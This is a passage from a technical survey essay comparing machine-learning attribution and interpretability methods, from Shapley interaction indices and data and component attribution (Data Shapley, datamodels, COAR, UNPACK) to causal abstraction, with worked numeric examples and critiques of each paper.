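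Their second axis is how much of the interactions an explanation includes. A feature's pure effect includes none of its interactions, its partial effect includes a share of them, and its full effect includes all of them. Fever's pure, partial and full effects are 5, 1 and −3. For F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the pure effect of x₁ is 1, the partial effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and the full effect is 3.

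The user also chooses what to explain (one prediction, the variance of the predictions or the model's expected error) and whether to report single features, groups or interactions. The framework therefore covers both local methods and global ones, which describe the model across a whole data set.

| Method | What it explains | How it fills in absent features | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One prediction | Baseline | Full |
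| SHAP, interventional | One prediction | Own distribution | Partial |
| Partial dependence plot | Average prediction at each value of a feature | Own distribution | Pure |
| Total Sobol' index | Variance, for independent features | Own distribution | Full |
| Permutation importance | Error | Own distribution | Full |
| SAGE | Error | Conditional in theory, own distribution in practice | Partial |

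Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the data and measures how much worse the model performs. SAGE is the Shapley version of this method. For a single feature, a pure or full effect takes much less computation than a partial one, because it requires evaluating the value function for only two coalitions.

Fumagalli and colleagues give the example of a language model that scores the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. The pure effect of "but" is negative, meaning that the word lowers the score on its own. Its partial and full effects are positive because it has strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". In this sentence, "but" raises the score by reversing the meaning of "bad".

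In the second example from Fumagalli and colleagues, boosted trees predict house prices in California. Median income has almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions, but it has a strong full effect because it interacts with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at pure effects would wrongly dismiss income. The interaction between latitude and longitude is negative, which they read as redundancy. If the features were independent, this term would be a variance and couldn't be negative, so the negative value must partly reflect how the two coordinates vary together in the data.

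In a synthetic test, the model ignores the fourth of its four features. When the features have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version still gives all four equally high pure effects.

### Fourteen methods as allocations of Taylor terms

A Taylor expansion expresses a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of its inputs' differences from a baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use this expansion to bring gradient methods into the same scheme. Terms with one feature are independent effects, and terms with several features are interactions. The terms that involve exactly the features in S sum to the dividend of S, so the expansion is a finer version of the Möbius transform.

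The finer terms can reveal differences between methods that dividends cannot. For example, with a baseline of zero, x₁x₂² has a single dividend. The Shapley value splits it equally between the two variables, while integrated gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents.

Deng and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for each of the fourteen methods and judge the allocations by three principles.

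| Principle | Methods that fail |
|---|---|
| The explanation covers nearly all of the expansion | Gradient × input, ε-rule, Grad-CAM |
| No term goes to a feature outside it | Occlusion of patches, αβ-rule, Deep Taylor |
| The shares of each term add up to the term | Occlusion of single features, occlusion of patches, Prediction Difference |

Deep Taylor is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and Prediction Difference averages occlusion over several baselines. The other six methods pass: the Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients over baselines), Deep SHAP, and two versions of DeepLIFT.

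The second principle identifies a real fault. If occluding a patch of an image removes an interaction between one of its pixels and a pixel elsewhere, every pixel in the patch gets credit for that interaction. The third principle is completeness applied term by term, so the objection to completeness applies to it too. Occlusion fails the third principle because it assigns the −8 to both fever and cough, but −3 is still the right answer for someone who wants to know how the patient's score would change without the fever.

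The formulas are also less uniform than they look. For DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and the αβ-rule, the theorems cover one layer of a network at a time. The DeepLIFT theorem can't extend to whole networks, because DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, and that function has only one Taylor expansion around a given baseline. The formula for gradient × input uses slopes at the input, whereas the general scheme uses slopes at the baseline. For example, the expansion of x₁x₂² around zero contains only a joint term. Gradient × input supposedly allocates only independent effects, so it should return zeros at (1, 1), but it returns 1 and 2.

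Deng and colleagues checked seven of the formulas on polynomials and on a small network trained on handwritten digits, and found average errors of at most 2.7 per cent. They placed the baseline at a random perturbation of the input and computed only first- and second-order terms, so the test provides little evidence about distant baselines or high-order interactions. They also caution that satisfying the three principles doesn't make an attribution ideal.

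### Attribution from first principles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think that axioms like these restrict the choice of method too much. If a method satisfies completeness, linearity and zero attribution for features that the model ignores, then on a smooth model it returns the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. They bound the remainder by a quantity that grows with the model's curvature and number of features, so these methods must agree on a linear model but may differ widely on a strongly curved one.

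The bound assumes that a small change in a model's outputs can cause only a proportionally small change in its attributions. Integrated gradients doesn't meet this condition. Adding ε sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε²) to a model changes its output by at most ε, but with a baseline of zero it changes the attribution of x₁ at (1, 1) by 1/ε.

Of the three axioms, Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build attributions up from simple functions. They start with a function of two features that returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. A feature gets credit if its value falls within the rectangle's range for that feature. They multiply the credit by the length of the rectangle's other side, because if the rectangle spans nearly all values of the second feature, only the condition on the first is informative. Many small rectangles can approximate any continuous function on the unit square. By linearity,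 their attributions add up, and in the limit the attribution of the first feature is

φ₁ = ∫ f(x₁, y) dy, with y running from 0 to 1

This is the average output with the first feature held fixed, which is what a partial dependence plot shows for evenly spread data. Other starting rules give other weighted averages of the model's outputs. The Riesz representation theorem, which Fanale also uses, implies that every linear method has this form if its attributions vary continuously with the model's outputs. The Shapley value also has this form. Fever's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the four scores, with weights of +1/2 for the two cases with a fever and −1/2 for the two without.

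For rectifier networks, the integral becomes a sum with one term for each linear region of the network. But giving up the other axioms has a drawback. In the half-and-half population, the partial dependence rule gives fever and cough 3.5 each for a patient who scores 2. A feature that the model ignores, such as eye colour, would get 3, the average score. The user can avoid this by choosing different weights, but then has to justify the weights instead of the axioms.

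### How to report interactions

An explanation can also include interactions up to a chosen order. At order 2, it has a number for each feature and each pair of features, so the sickness score needs only 5 and 5 for the two features and −8 for the pair. Joint effects above the chosen order are harder to handle, because the explanation has to assign them to smaller groups of features.

The axioms of linearity, symmetry, efficiency and zero credit for unused features determine a unique answer for single features, but not for interactions. Each index therefore needs a further requirement, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare the resulting conflicts. Deng and colleagues' example of a scene classifier illustrates them. A desk, a lamp and a book each add nothing through this interaction, and neither does any pair, but all three together add 2 to the score for "study room".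 At order 2, the indices report this joint effect as follows:

| Index | Further requirement | Each object | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Larger interactions follow recursively from smaller ones | 2/3 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | Joint effects above the limit go to the largest groups allowed | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Faith-Shap | The numbers are the best-fitting polynomial | −1/3 | 1 | 2 |

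The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features, which already add up to 2, so reporting pairs as well breaks efficiency. Shapley–Taylor leaves the main effects unchanged and satisfies efficiency, but Tsai and colleagues object that it assigns too much to the largest groups, here the pairs.

Faith-Shap extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP from linear functions to polynomials, and requires the polynomial to match the model exactly on the empty and full coalitions. The polynomial returns −1/3 for one object and 1/3 for two, while the model returns 0 for both. Shapley–Taylor correctly gives 0 for one object but gives 2/3 for two. Faith-Shap has the smaller squared error, but its negative value for one object could mislead a reader into thinking that a desk on its own counts against a study room. Faith-Shap is therefore a good choice for predicting the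 output on arbitrary subsets, but Shapley–Taylor is safer for reading off what each feature does alone.

### When attributions recover the model exactly

A generalised additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, which people can plot and inspect. A model of order n also includes joint terms for up to n features. Bordt and von Luxburg connect such models to Shapley values through a family of explanations called n-Shapley values. These range from ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 to the full set of dividends when n equals the number of features.

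They prove that if a model is additive of order n, then n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, all computed to order n, recover its components exactly. This holds for the interventional value function even when the features are correlated, but for the conditional value function the features must be independent. To check this, they trained an additive model on a travel data set and ran the default Kernel SHAP on it. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

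The result shows that one number per feature loses no information when the model's features don't interact, even if the model is non-linear. Bordt and von Luxburg also disagree with the local approximation view. They deny that Shapley values approximate the function locally, because the values depend on the model's outputs when some features are replaced, and those altered inputs can be far from the original. Han and colleagues can include Kernel SHAP only because their definition of a neighbourhood allows such distant inputs.

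Bordt and von Luxburg compared the accuracy and degree of interaction of additive models, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four small data sets. The additive models were fairly accurate, though on the more complex data sets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high degrees of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the additive models. Yet one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the similar examples that decided it. A long list of interactions may therefore mean only that splitting the model into main effects and interactions is an unsuitable way to explain it.

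### Too many terms

The obvious objection to a full decomposition is its size, since it has one term for every coalition. Even an explanation that stops at pairs has 499,500 pair terms for a text of 1,000 words.

The terms are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of one high-order interaction, using up to a million samples to estimate the value function. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but not a seven-way one, though they could detect it reliably. With too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that didn't exist.

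One way around the problem is to build the decomposition into the model, though this doesn't help explain an existing language model. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) builds it in by using a statistical model that represents every main effect and interaction explicitly. Computing the model's Shapley values takes time proportional to the square of the number of features, and the values come with a measure of uncertainty.

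For language models, researchers instead rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of the possible interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) looks for these interactions with a Fourier transform over coalitions. For the sickness score, the Fourier coefficients are 3, −0.5, −0.5 and −2, which match the sizes of the components in the ANOVA table. Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than dividends. The dividend of ten features is a signed sum of 1,024 model outputs, so independent errors in those outputs produce an error 32 times as large in the dividend. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so such errors shrink. After finding a sparse approximation to the model, SPEX can convert it into dividends.

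Like OddSHAP, *ProxySPEX* (2025) first fits boosted trees, in this case to the language model's outputs on masked inputs. It then extracts a sparse Fourier representation from the trees. In one test, each method had to choose a fixed number of features whose removal would change the language model's output the most. ProxySPEX found significantly more influential features than the lasso, which doesn't account for interactions. SPEX beat the lasso only on sentiment analysis, because it didn't collect enough masked inputs on the other tasks. Sparsity alone is therefore not enough to find the influential features from a small number of masked inputs.

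It is much less clear that people can understand the output. Fumagalli and colleagues say that a full set of 2^M dividends is difficult to interpret, and Bordt and von Luxburg note that additive models become harder to interpret as their order rises. A sparse list is shorter, but its entries are still hard to use one at a time. To predict the effect of deleting "but" from a sentence, a reader has to add its main effect to every interaction that includes it, some positive and some negative. This means adding 5 and −8 for fever, and 13 numbers for a word in a dozen interactions. ProxySPEX uses an optimisation program for the equivalent search over groups of words, which suits automated debugging better than it suits a doctor or a loan applicant reading an explanation.

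## One set of techniques for inputs, training data and components

A researcher can find out what a model's output depended on by deleting a word from the input, an example from the training set or a neuron from the network. These approaches are called feature, data and component attribution. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that separate research communities have developed the same techniques for all three with little contact. Two of the team, Han and Lakkaraju, had earlier worked on the local approximation view, which covers only features.

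Zhang and colleagues name three shared techniques. Perturbation methods change or remove input features, training examples or model components and measure the effect on the output. Gradient methods estimate that effect from a derivative. Linear approximation fits a linear model to the outputs of many perturbed runs and uses its weights as scores.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
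|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, one item at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Perturbation, Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradient | Gradient × input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

Leave-one-out retraining trains the model again without one example. Influence functions use first and second derivatives of the loss to estimate the result without retraining. Activation patching, a causal test, replaces one internal activation with its value from a run on a different input.

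The rows overlap. As Zhang and colleagues note, LIME is also a perturbation method, because it perturbs the input to get the outputs it fits. The comparison across columns is not entirely new, since Ghorbani and Zou (2020) had already sorted Shapley methods in *Neuron Shapley* by whether they score features, training samples or elements of the model.

### Shapley values with three kinds of player

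The Shapley formula requires only a set of players and a value for each coalition, so it works for inputs, training data and components. The computation needed to find one coalition's value differs enormously among the three.

| Players | A coalition | One evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The features left in the input | One run of the model per background example |
| Training examples | A subset of the training set | Training a new model and testing it |
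| Neurons | A subnetwork, with all other neurons held at their average output | Testing the altered network, with no retraining |

In *What is your data worth?* (2019), Ghorbani and Zou introduced Data Shapley partly to work out how to pay people for their data. In their example, 1,000 patients supply records for a model that predicts heart disease, and the payoff is the model's accuracy on other patients. The 2022 survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* calls this setup the data valuation game.

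Leave-one-out retraining is a poor way to set payments for training records. If two records are identical, deleting either one barely changes the model, so both get a value near zero. The Shapley value averages a record's contribution over all the orders in which records could be added, so each copy gets credit in the orders where it comes before the other.

To estimate the values, Ghorbani and Zou put the records in a random order, add them one at a time, and retrain after each addition. They stop once accuracy is close to that of the full data set and count the remaining contributions as zero. A single order of 1,000 records can still take up to 1,000 training runs. In three data sets with some wrong labels, the mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest values, so a person checking from the lowest value up would find them early. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for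 a logistic regression, but were about as good as random checking for the other two models.

Ghorbani and Zou also claim that their formula is unique, up to a constant factor, given symmetry, additivity and zero credit for useless data. These three properties aren't enough, because the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, also has all three. In Shapley's glove market, the Banzhaf value gives the left-glove owner 3/4 and each right-glove owner 1/4, a ratio of 3 to 1, whereas the Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/6, a ratio of 4 to 1. Excluding the Banzhaf value requires efficiency as well. This matters in practice because researchers have since built Data Banzhaf, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more robust to noise than Data Shapley.

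One evaluation takes much less computation for neurons. Neuron Shapley switches off a filter in an image network by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, and leaves the weights unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They wanted only the most important filters, so they stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval no longer included the cut-off for the top 100. In a test on a smaller network, this reduced the number of samples about tenfold. Switching off the top 10 filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and switching off the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, while switching off 20 random filters made no difference.

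The shortcuts in the two methods show that the same formula behaves differently for training data and neurons. Training examples added late contribute almost nothing, because the model is already nearly as good as it will get, so Data Shapley mostly reflects what an example adds to a small training set. In Neuron Shapley, the filters added early contribute almost nothing, because a network with most of its filters switched off doesn't work. A filter's value therefore mostly reflects what it adds to a network that is complete enough to function.

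Both methods also usually divide up accuracy over a whole test set, whereas SHAP divides up one prediction. Both are easy to adapt to a single test case, because accuracy is an average over test cases and Shapley values are additive.

### Linear fits to random subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, apply LIME's approach to training examples:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set.
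2. Train a new model on it.
3. Record how the new model scores one chosen test image.
4. Repeat many times, then fit a linear function that predicts the score from which examples were in the subset.

The weight on each training example is its attribution. The score is the correct-class margin, which is the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. This takes about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors, which can train 40,000 models a day. The same models are used for every test image, so only the regression has to be repeated. On new subsets, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins averaged over training runs. For about half of the test images, using the weights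 to choose and remove fewer than 200 training images, or 0.4 per cent of the data, was enough to make the model misclassify the image.

TRAK, a 2023 method, avoids most of this training. According to Zhang and colleagues, it estimates datamodels in a transformed space where the learning problem is convex, and averages the results over far fewer trained models.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR, which applies the regression to components. COAR repeatedly sets the weights of a random subset of components to zero, runs the network on one input and records the correct-class margin, then fits a linear function as before. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, Shah and colleagues used 100,000 runs, each with 5 per cent of the filters (1,136) switched off. Their three main experiments used between 50,000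 and 200,000 runs each. COAR needs a similar number of evaluations to datamodels, but none of them requires training a model.

The three regressions sample different neighbourhoods. LIME gives more weight to inputs close to the original, datamodels use half the training set, and COAR keeps 90 to 95 per cent of the network. The choice affects what the weights describe, as it did in the fever and cough example. When COAR was fitted on a smaller network with 10 per cent of the components off, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the true margins at that fraction and 0.68 with 15 per cent off. Weighting the subsets by the Shapley kernel instead would make the same regression return Data Shapley or Neuron Shapley values, since the theorem behind Kernel SHAP holds for any value function.

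### How attribution patching inherits a flaw of gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is a first-order approximation, so it is inaccurate where the output depends nonlinearly on the activations.

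Suppose the output depends on one activation as f(a) = a². The activation is 3 on the clean input and 1 on a corrupted input. Patching in the corrupted value changes the output from 9 to 1:

True change: 1² − 3² = −8

The derivative is 2a, which is 6 at the clean activation:

First-order estimate: 6 × (1 − 3) = −12

Averaging the derivative along the path from 3 to 1 gives 4 instead of 6:

Path estimate: 4 × (1 − 3) = −8

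Zhang and colleagues describe attribution patching in the opposite direction, taking the derivative in the corrupted run and patching in the clean value. The estimate is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, half the true change of 8. In the other direction, the method overstates the effect by half.

Attribution patching shares the levelling-off problem of plain gradients, and the remedy used for input features also works here. *Sparse feature circuits*, a 2024 method that Zhang and colleagues describe, can use integrated gradients on internal activations, which requires more passes through the network.

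Zhang and colleagues also group integrated gradients with TracIn and path patching as methods that "trace a path", but each follows a different kind of path. Integrated gradients follows a line from a baseline to the input. TracIn, a data attribution method, follows the model's parameters through training and adds up how well the gradients for a training example and a test example align at each step. Path patching follows a route through the network's components. Only the first two add up gradients along the path, so the grouping does little to explain how path patching works or when it fails.

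### What transfers have gained

Zhang and colleagues support their position by surveying methods and report no new experiments. The strongest evidence that transfers are useful comes from individual methods, above all COAR. On ResNet-50, its predictions for unseen sets of switched-off filters had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins. The best alternative, which switches off one filter at a time and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. COAR presumably does better because it measures each filter's effect while many others are also off.

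Shah and colleagues then used COAR scores to decide which filters to switch off permanently. In one test, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 after adding a blue square to half of the aeroplane images. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89 to 37 per cent. Switching off 25 filters raised that accuracy to 84 per cent, and accuracy on images without the square changed by at most 1 per cent. In another test, switching off 26 filters in a face classifier raised accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately from 47 to 85 per cent, but reduced overall test accuracy by 5 per cent.

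Not every method transfers well from inputs to components. Shah and colleagues also tested neuron conductance and internal influence, which adapt integrated gradients to components, and both had low correlations on all three networks. Averaging a gradient along a path helps only if the path leads to the change being predicted. These methods were built around changes to the input, while the test sets a component's weights to zero, which probably explains the low correlations.

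Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for new methods in the empty cells of their longer table. For example, second derivatives are common in feature and data attribution but not yet in component attribution. They also suggest extending the local approximation framework to inputs, training data and components. Datamodels and COAR already fit a simple function by definition, but it is still unclear whether the gradient methods for data and components do too. Some cells may be empty for good reason. Zhang and colleagues consider learning a mask over training examples unpromising, because the mask would be very large and would have to be learned at the same time as the model.

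### Token and component scores from one graph

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, go beyond sharing a technique and get token scores, component scores and the routes between them from a single calculation. Their method, UNPACK, works on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer's attention heads move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process each token separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later components take as input.

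Chen and colleagues treat each component as a lookup that computes matching scores and uses them to select from a list of stored or computed values. If the selections are held fixed at their values for the given input, each matching score is a sum of contributions from earlier components. UNPACK starts with the output for the predicted token and passes credit backwards, dividing it in proportion to these contributions, until all of it reaches the input tokens. The size of a component's contribution to later matching scores measures its influence on them. The routes are the paths the credit takes, and each token's attribution is the credit that reaches it.

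They checked each of the three results separately:

- For the component scores, they removed a component's output from what later attention heads or later MLPs read, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between score and damage, which compares rankings, was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These are averages of the correlations within each layer.
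- For the routes, they used a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Earlier researchers had mapped the attention heads involved by patching. With the first layer left out, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95 per cent of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better.
- For the token scores, they blanked out tokens in order of importance and measured the fall in the predicted word's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085, against 0.084 for the best existing method they tested and about zero for a random order.

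The high correlations come from an easy test. The component score measures the size of a component's output to later layers, and the ablation removes that same output. Chen and colleagues also tested only five components in most layers, chosen to cover the range of scores, and well-spread scores are easier to rank. They computed these scores before dividing any credit, so the correlations are no evidence for the routes or the token scores.

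Dividing credit in proportion to contributions can produce very large numbers. If two components contribute +3 and −2.9 to a matching score of 0.1, one unit of credit is split into +30 and −29, and such numbers would grow at every step. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80 per cent of the total size of the contributions, here 0.8 × 5.9 = 4.72. The components then get about +0.64 and −0.61, which sum to 0.02 instead of 1, so the correction does not preserve completeness where contributions nearly cancel. Without the correction, the token scores were no better than chance in a small test on 15 prompts.

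Chen and colleagues stress that a contribution is not a causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on the name task and kept it on control prompts in which no name was repeated, while the heads that patching had identified lost much of their credit on those prompts. The first layer seems to act as a constant background, but seeing this required matched control prompts, which don't exist for every task. The method also assumes that the normalisation layers are placed as they are in GPT-2 and the models tested here. It leaves out training data, so it joins only inputs and components.

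### Removing an example and removing a neuron

The main objection to the three-object framework is that "remove" means something different for each object. A model trained without a particular example is an ordinary model that someone could have trained in the first place. Removing a neuron from a trained network has no such equivalent, because the other neurons were trained together with it. Shah and colleagues accept this under the heading "Ablation is not removal". Setting weights to zero shifts the network's activations to values they don't normally take, and COAR's stated aim is to predict the effect of that shift. Holding a filter at its average output, as Ghorbani and Zou do, preserves the average signal, but a network with thousands of filters held this way at once is still far from anything that training produced.

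Retraining has a drawback too, because it changes the model being explained. Networks trained on the same data can behave quite differently depending on the random seed, and Ilyas and colleagues say that datamodels describe a class of models, not a specific one. A COAR score describes one trained network, so a datamodel and a COAR score may both be right even when they disagree about a prediction.

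Shared algebra doesn't make the scores comparable either. Take a model with one input and one weight, f = wx, where w = 3 and x = 2. Setting the input to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so the input gets a score of 6. Setting the weight to zero does the same, so the weight also gets 6. The training examples that led to a weight of 3 instead of 0 could also get a score of 6. Each score correctly measures the effect of a different change, but the scores can't be added, and it makes no sense to ask whether the input or the weight mattered more. UNPACK avoids part of this problem because its token scores are sums over routes that pass through known components. Even with UNPACK, adding a token's score to a component's would count some contributions twice.

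Zhang and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that the three fields have done well separately and should stay separate, because each has its own natural comparisons. Data attribution, for example, competes with other ways of choosing training data, and component attribution with ways of pruning networks. They reply that this doesn't rule out a common view, which can still suggest new research. That is fair, but it shows only that unification is possible. The evidence for its benefits is still a handful of methods like COAR.

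Other critics might prefer to classify methods differently, such as by whether they need access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues answer that this works for features but not for components, where every method needs that access. They concede that some methods, including data attribution by reinforcement learning, fit none of their three techniques, but say that most representative methods do fit.

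Zhang and colleagues also consider an argument by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) that research communities attach different meanings to attribution for historical and cultural reasons. They regard this as compatible with their position, since the differences would then lie in the communities rather than the methods. Their reply overlooks that some of the differences are in the counterfactuals. A retrained model and a damaged one would still differ even if everyone agreed on the vocabulary.

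## Causal abstraction as a common framework for model internals

A network that adds three numbers might first compute a + b or b + c. SHAP and LIME give the same attributions in both cases, because they depend only on the network's outputs, which are identical. Causal abstraction tests whether a simple causal model, such as "compute a + b, then add c", correctly describes the computation inside the network. On this view, interpretability methods all test some causal model of the network, and how they divide credit is secondary.

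Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Causal Abstraction* (2025; preprint 2023). They offer causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which they define as reverse engineering a model's internals in terms of an algorithm that people can understand. Saphra and Wiegreffe have argued that the term often signals a cultural identity within AI alignment more than a research programme. Geiger and colleagues use it in a narrower technical sense, to mean the causal analysis of a model's internal mechanisms.

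Although we can read off every weight and activation in a network, nobody can understand its mechanisms in that form. A short algorithm is easy to understand, but it may have nothing to do with what the network does. Causal abstraction gives a condition under which the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

### Alignments and interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. The hypothesised algorithm is a much smaller causal model. For adding three numbers, it has the inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable S = a + b, and the output S + c. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and sets the variable to a chosen value. If we set S to 9, the output is 9 + c, whatever a and b are.

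An alignment divides the network's activations into one group for each variable of the algorithm and one group for activations that correspond to no variable. It also maps the values in each variable's group to values of that variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two still agree after matching interventions on both.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, also called activation patching:

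1. Run the network on a base input, here (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, here (4, 5, 6), and save the activations aligned with S. They should encode 9.
3. Run the base input again, but insert the saved activations.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, which gives 9 + 3 = 12, and compare the two outputs.

An output of 12 fits the hypothesis that the activations hold a + b, but the network would also output 12 if they held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). The outputs match because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the output by 6. The source (4, 6, 10) separates the three hypotheses, because the output would be 13 for a + b, 17 for b + c and 16 for a + c.

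A convincing test therefore needs many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchanges for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network that held b + c would score 50 per cent on the two tests above. If the base and source are always the same input, the interchange changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

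An algorithm can match a network's output on every input and still misdescribe how the network computes it. The preprint describes a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers as half of their sum plus half of their absolute difference. Geiger and colleagues simplify it to an algorithm that records which number is larger and then outputs that number, and they present this as a valid abstraction. The outputs agree for every pair of inputs, but they can differ after an intervention. Suppose we run the network on (1, 2) and replace the values of its difference neurons with those from (8, 3). The corresponding change makes the algorithm record the first number as larger, so it outputs 1. The network outputs half of 3 plus half of 5, which is 4. The example fails the paper's own definition because the neurons hold the size of the difference as well as its sign.

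In their larger example, Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand to implement an algorithm that takes two pairs of shapes and returns True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 interchanges for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 that replace both variables from separate sources. According to the paper, their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree in all these cases.

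Trained networks are harder to align because a concept may be spread over many neurons, and a single neuron may help represent several concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. In the simplest case, the concepts lie along tilted axes. If two neurons hold two yes-or-no values rotated by 20 degrees, neither neuron matches either value, but rotating the activations back recovers both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation, adjusting it until inserting the source's values along the chosen directions changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that this works on a network trained on the task with the shapes, although the algorithm is not apparent from the network's weights.

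### Other methods in the same terms

| Method | What the researcher does | Causal model that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Compares outputs on inputs near the original | Input → output |
| Activation patching | Inserts an activation from another input | Any model with a variable aligned to that activation |
| Causal mediation analysis | Uses patching to measure the effect that passes through an activation | Input → mediator → output |
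| Concept erasure | Removes information about a concept from an activation | Input and a switch for "concept erased" → output |
| Circuit analysis | Cuts all connections outside a chosen set | Input and a switch for "other connections cut" → output |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a longer list of features, mostly zero | None by themselves; they supply variables to align |
| Steering | Adds a vector to an activation | Any model whose interventions correspond to the added vectors |

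The adding network shows how mediation analysis fits into causal abstraction. Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. Inserting only the new value of a + b raises the output to 12, so 6 of the 9 pass through that variable and the other 3 come from c. An activation mediates the effect completely if patching it alone reproduces the whole change.

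Concept erasure and circuit analysis are both forms of ablation, which disables part of a network to see what that part does. Their causal models contain only an input, an output and a switch, with no variable for the concept itself. Geiger and colleagues point out that an ablation can therefore show that a network uses a concept but not how. They also class causal scrubbing, a stricter test, as ablation. It replaces activations throughout the network with ones from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The hypothesis includes a detailed algorithm, but causal scrubbing uses it only to choose those inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

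Sparse autoencoders fit causal abstraction less neatly. One that reconstructed the original activations perfectly would describe the same network with different variables, but in practice the reconstruction always has some error, so the description is approximate. Steering has a different limitation. It can show how to control a network without showing how the network computes its answer, because a steering vector can change the output through activations that play no part in that computation. Suppose the adding network had a spare unit that is always zero and feeds into the output. Steering that unit could raise the answer by any amount, but an interchange would have no effect because it would replace zero with zero.

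Both the preprint and the journal version include a section on LIME, although neither abstract lists it among the unified methods. LIME is only loosely connected to causal abstraction because it compares two input-output functions near one input, which amounts to a causal model with only two variables. Geiger and colleagues say that this reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output. Integrated gradients is more closely connected, since it can be applied to internal activations with the source's activations as the baseline. By completeness, the attributions then add up to the change that the interchange would cause. In the adding network, moving a + b from 9 to 3 contributes −6, and 6 − (−6) gives 12. Running the interchange directly takes less work.

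Several of these translations are easy to make, much as any list of numbers fits Lundberg and Lee's additive form. One can describe almost any experiment with a switch as a three-variable causal model. The translations still help show which claims a result supports. A successful ablation tests the switch, but a claim about the algorithm also requires an interchange intervention.

### Almost any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

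The definition of causal abstraction lets an alignment pass the activations through any reversible function, not just a rotation, before assigning them to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. Their proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, chiefly that different inputs lead to different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

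Suppose a network copies a, b and c into a hidden layer and adds all three at the end. Someone proposes that it instead computes the product ab and the difference a − b, then works out the sum from those two values and c. If a and b are positive, their product and difference determine them, so a reversible map exists between the copied numbers and the proposed variables.

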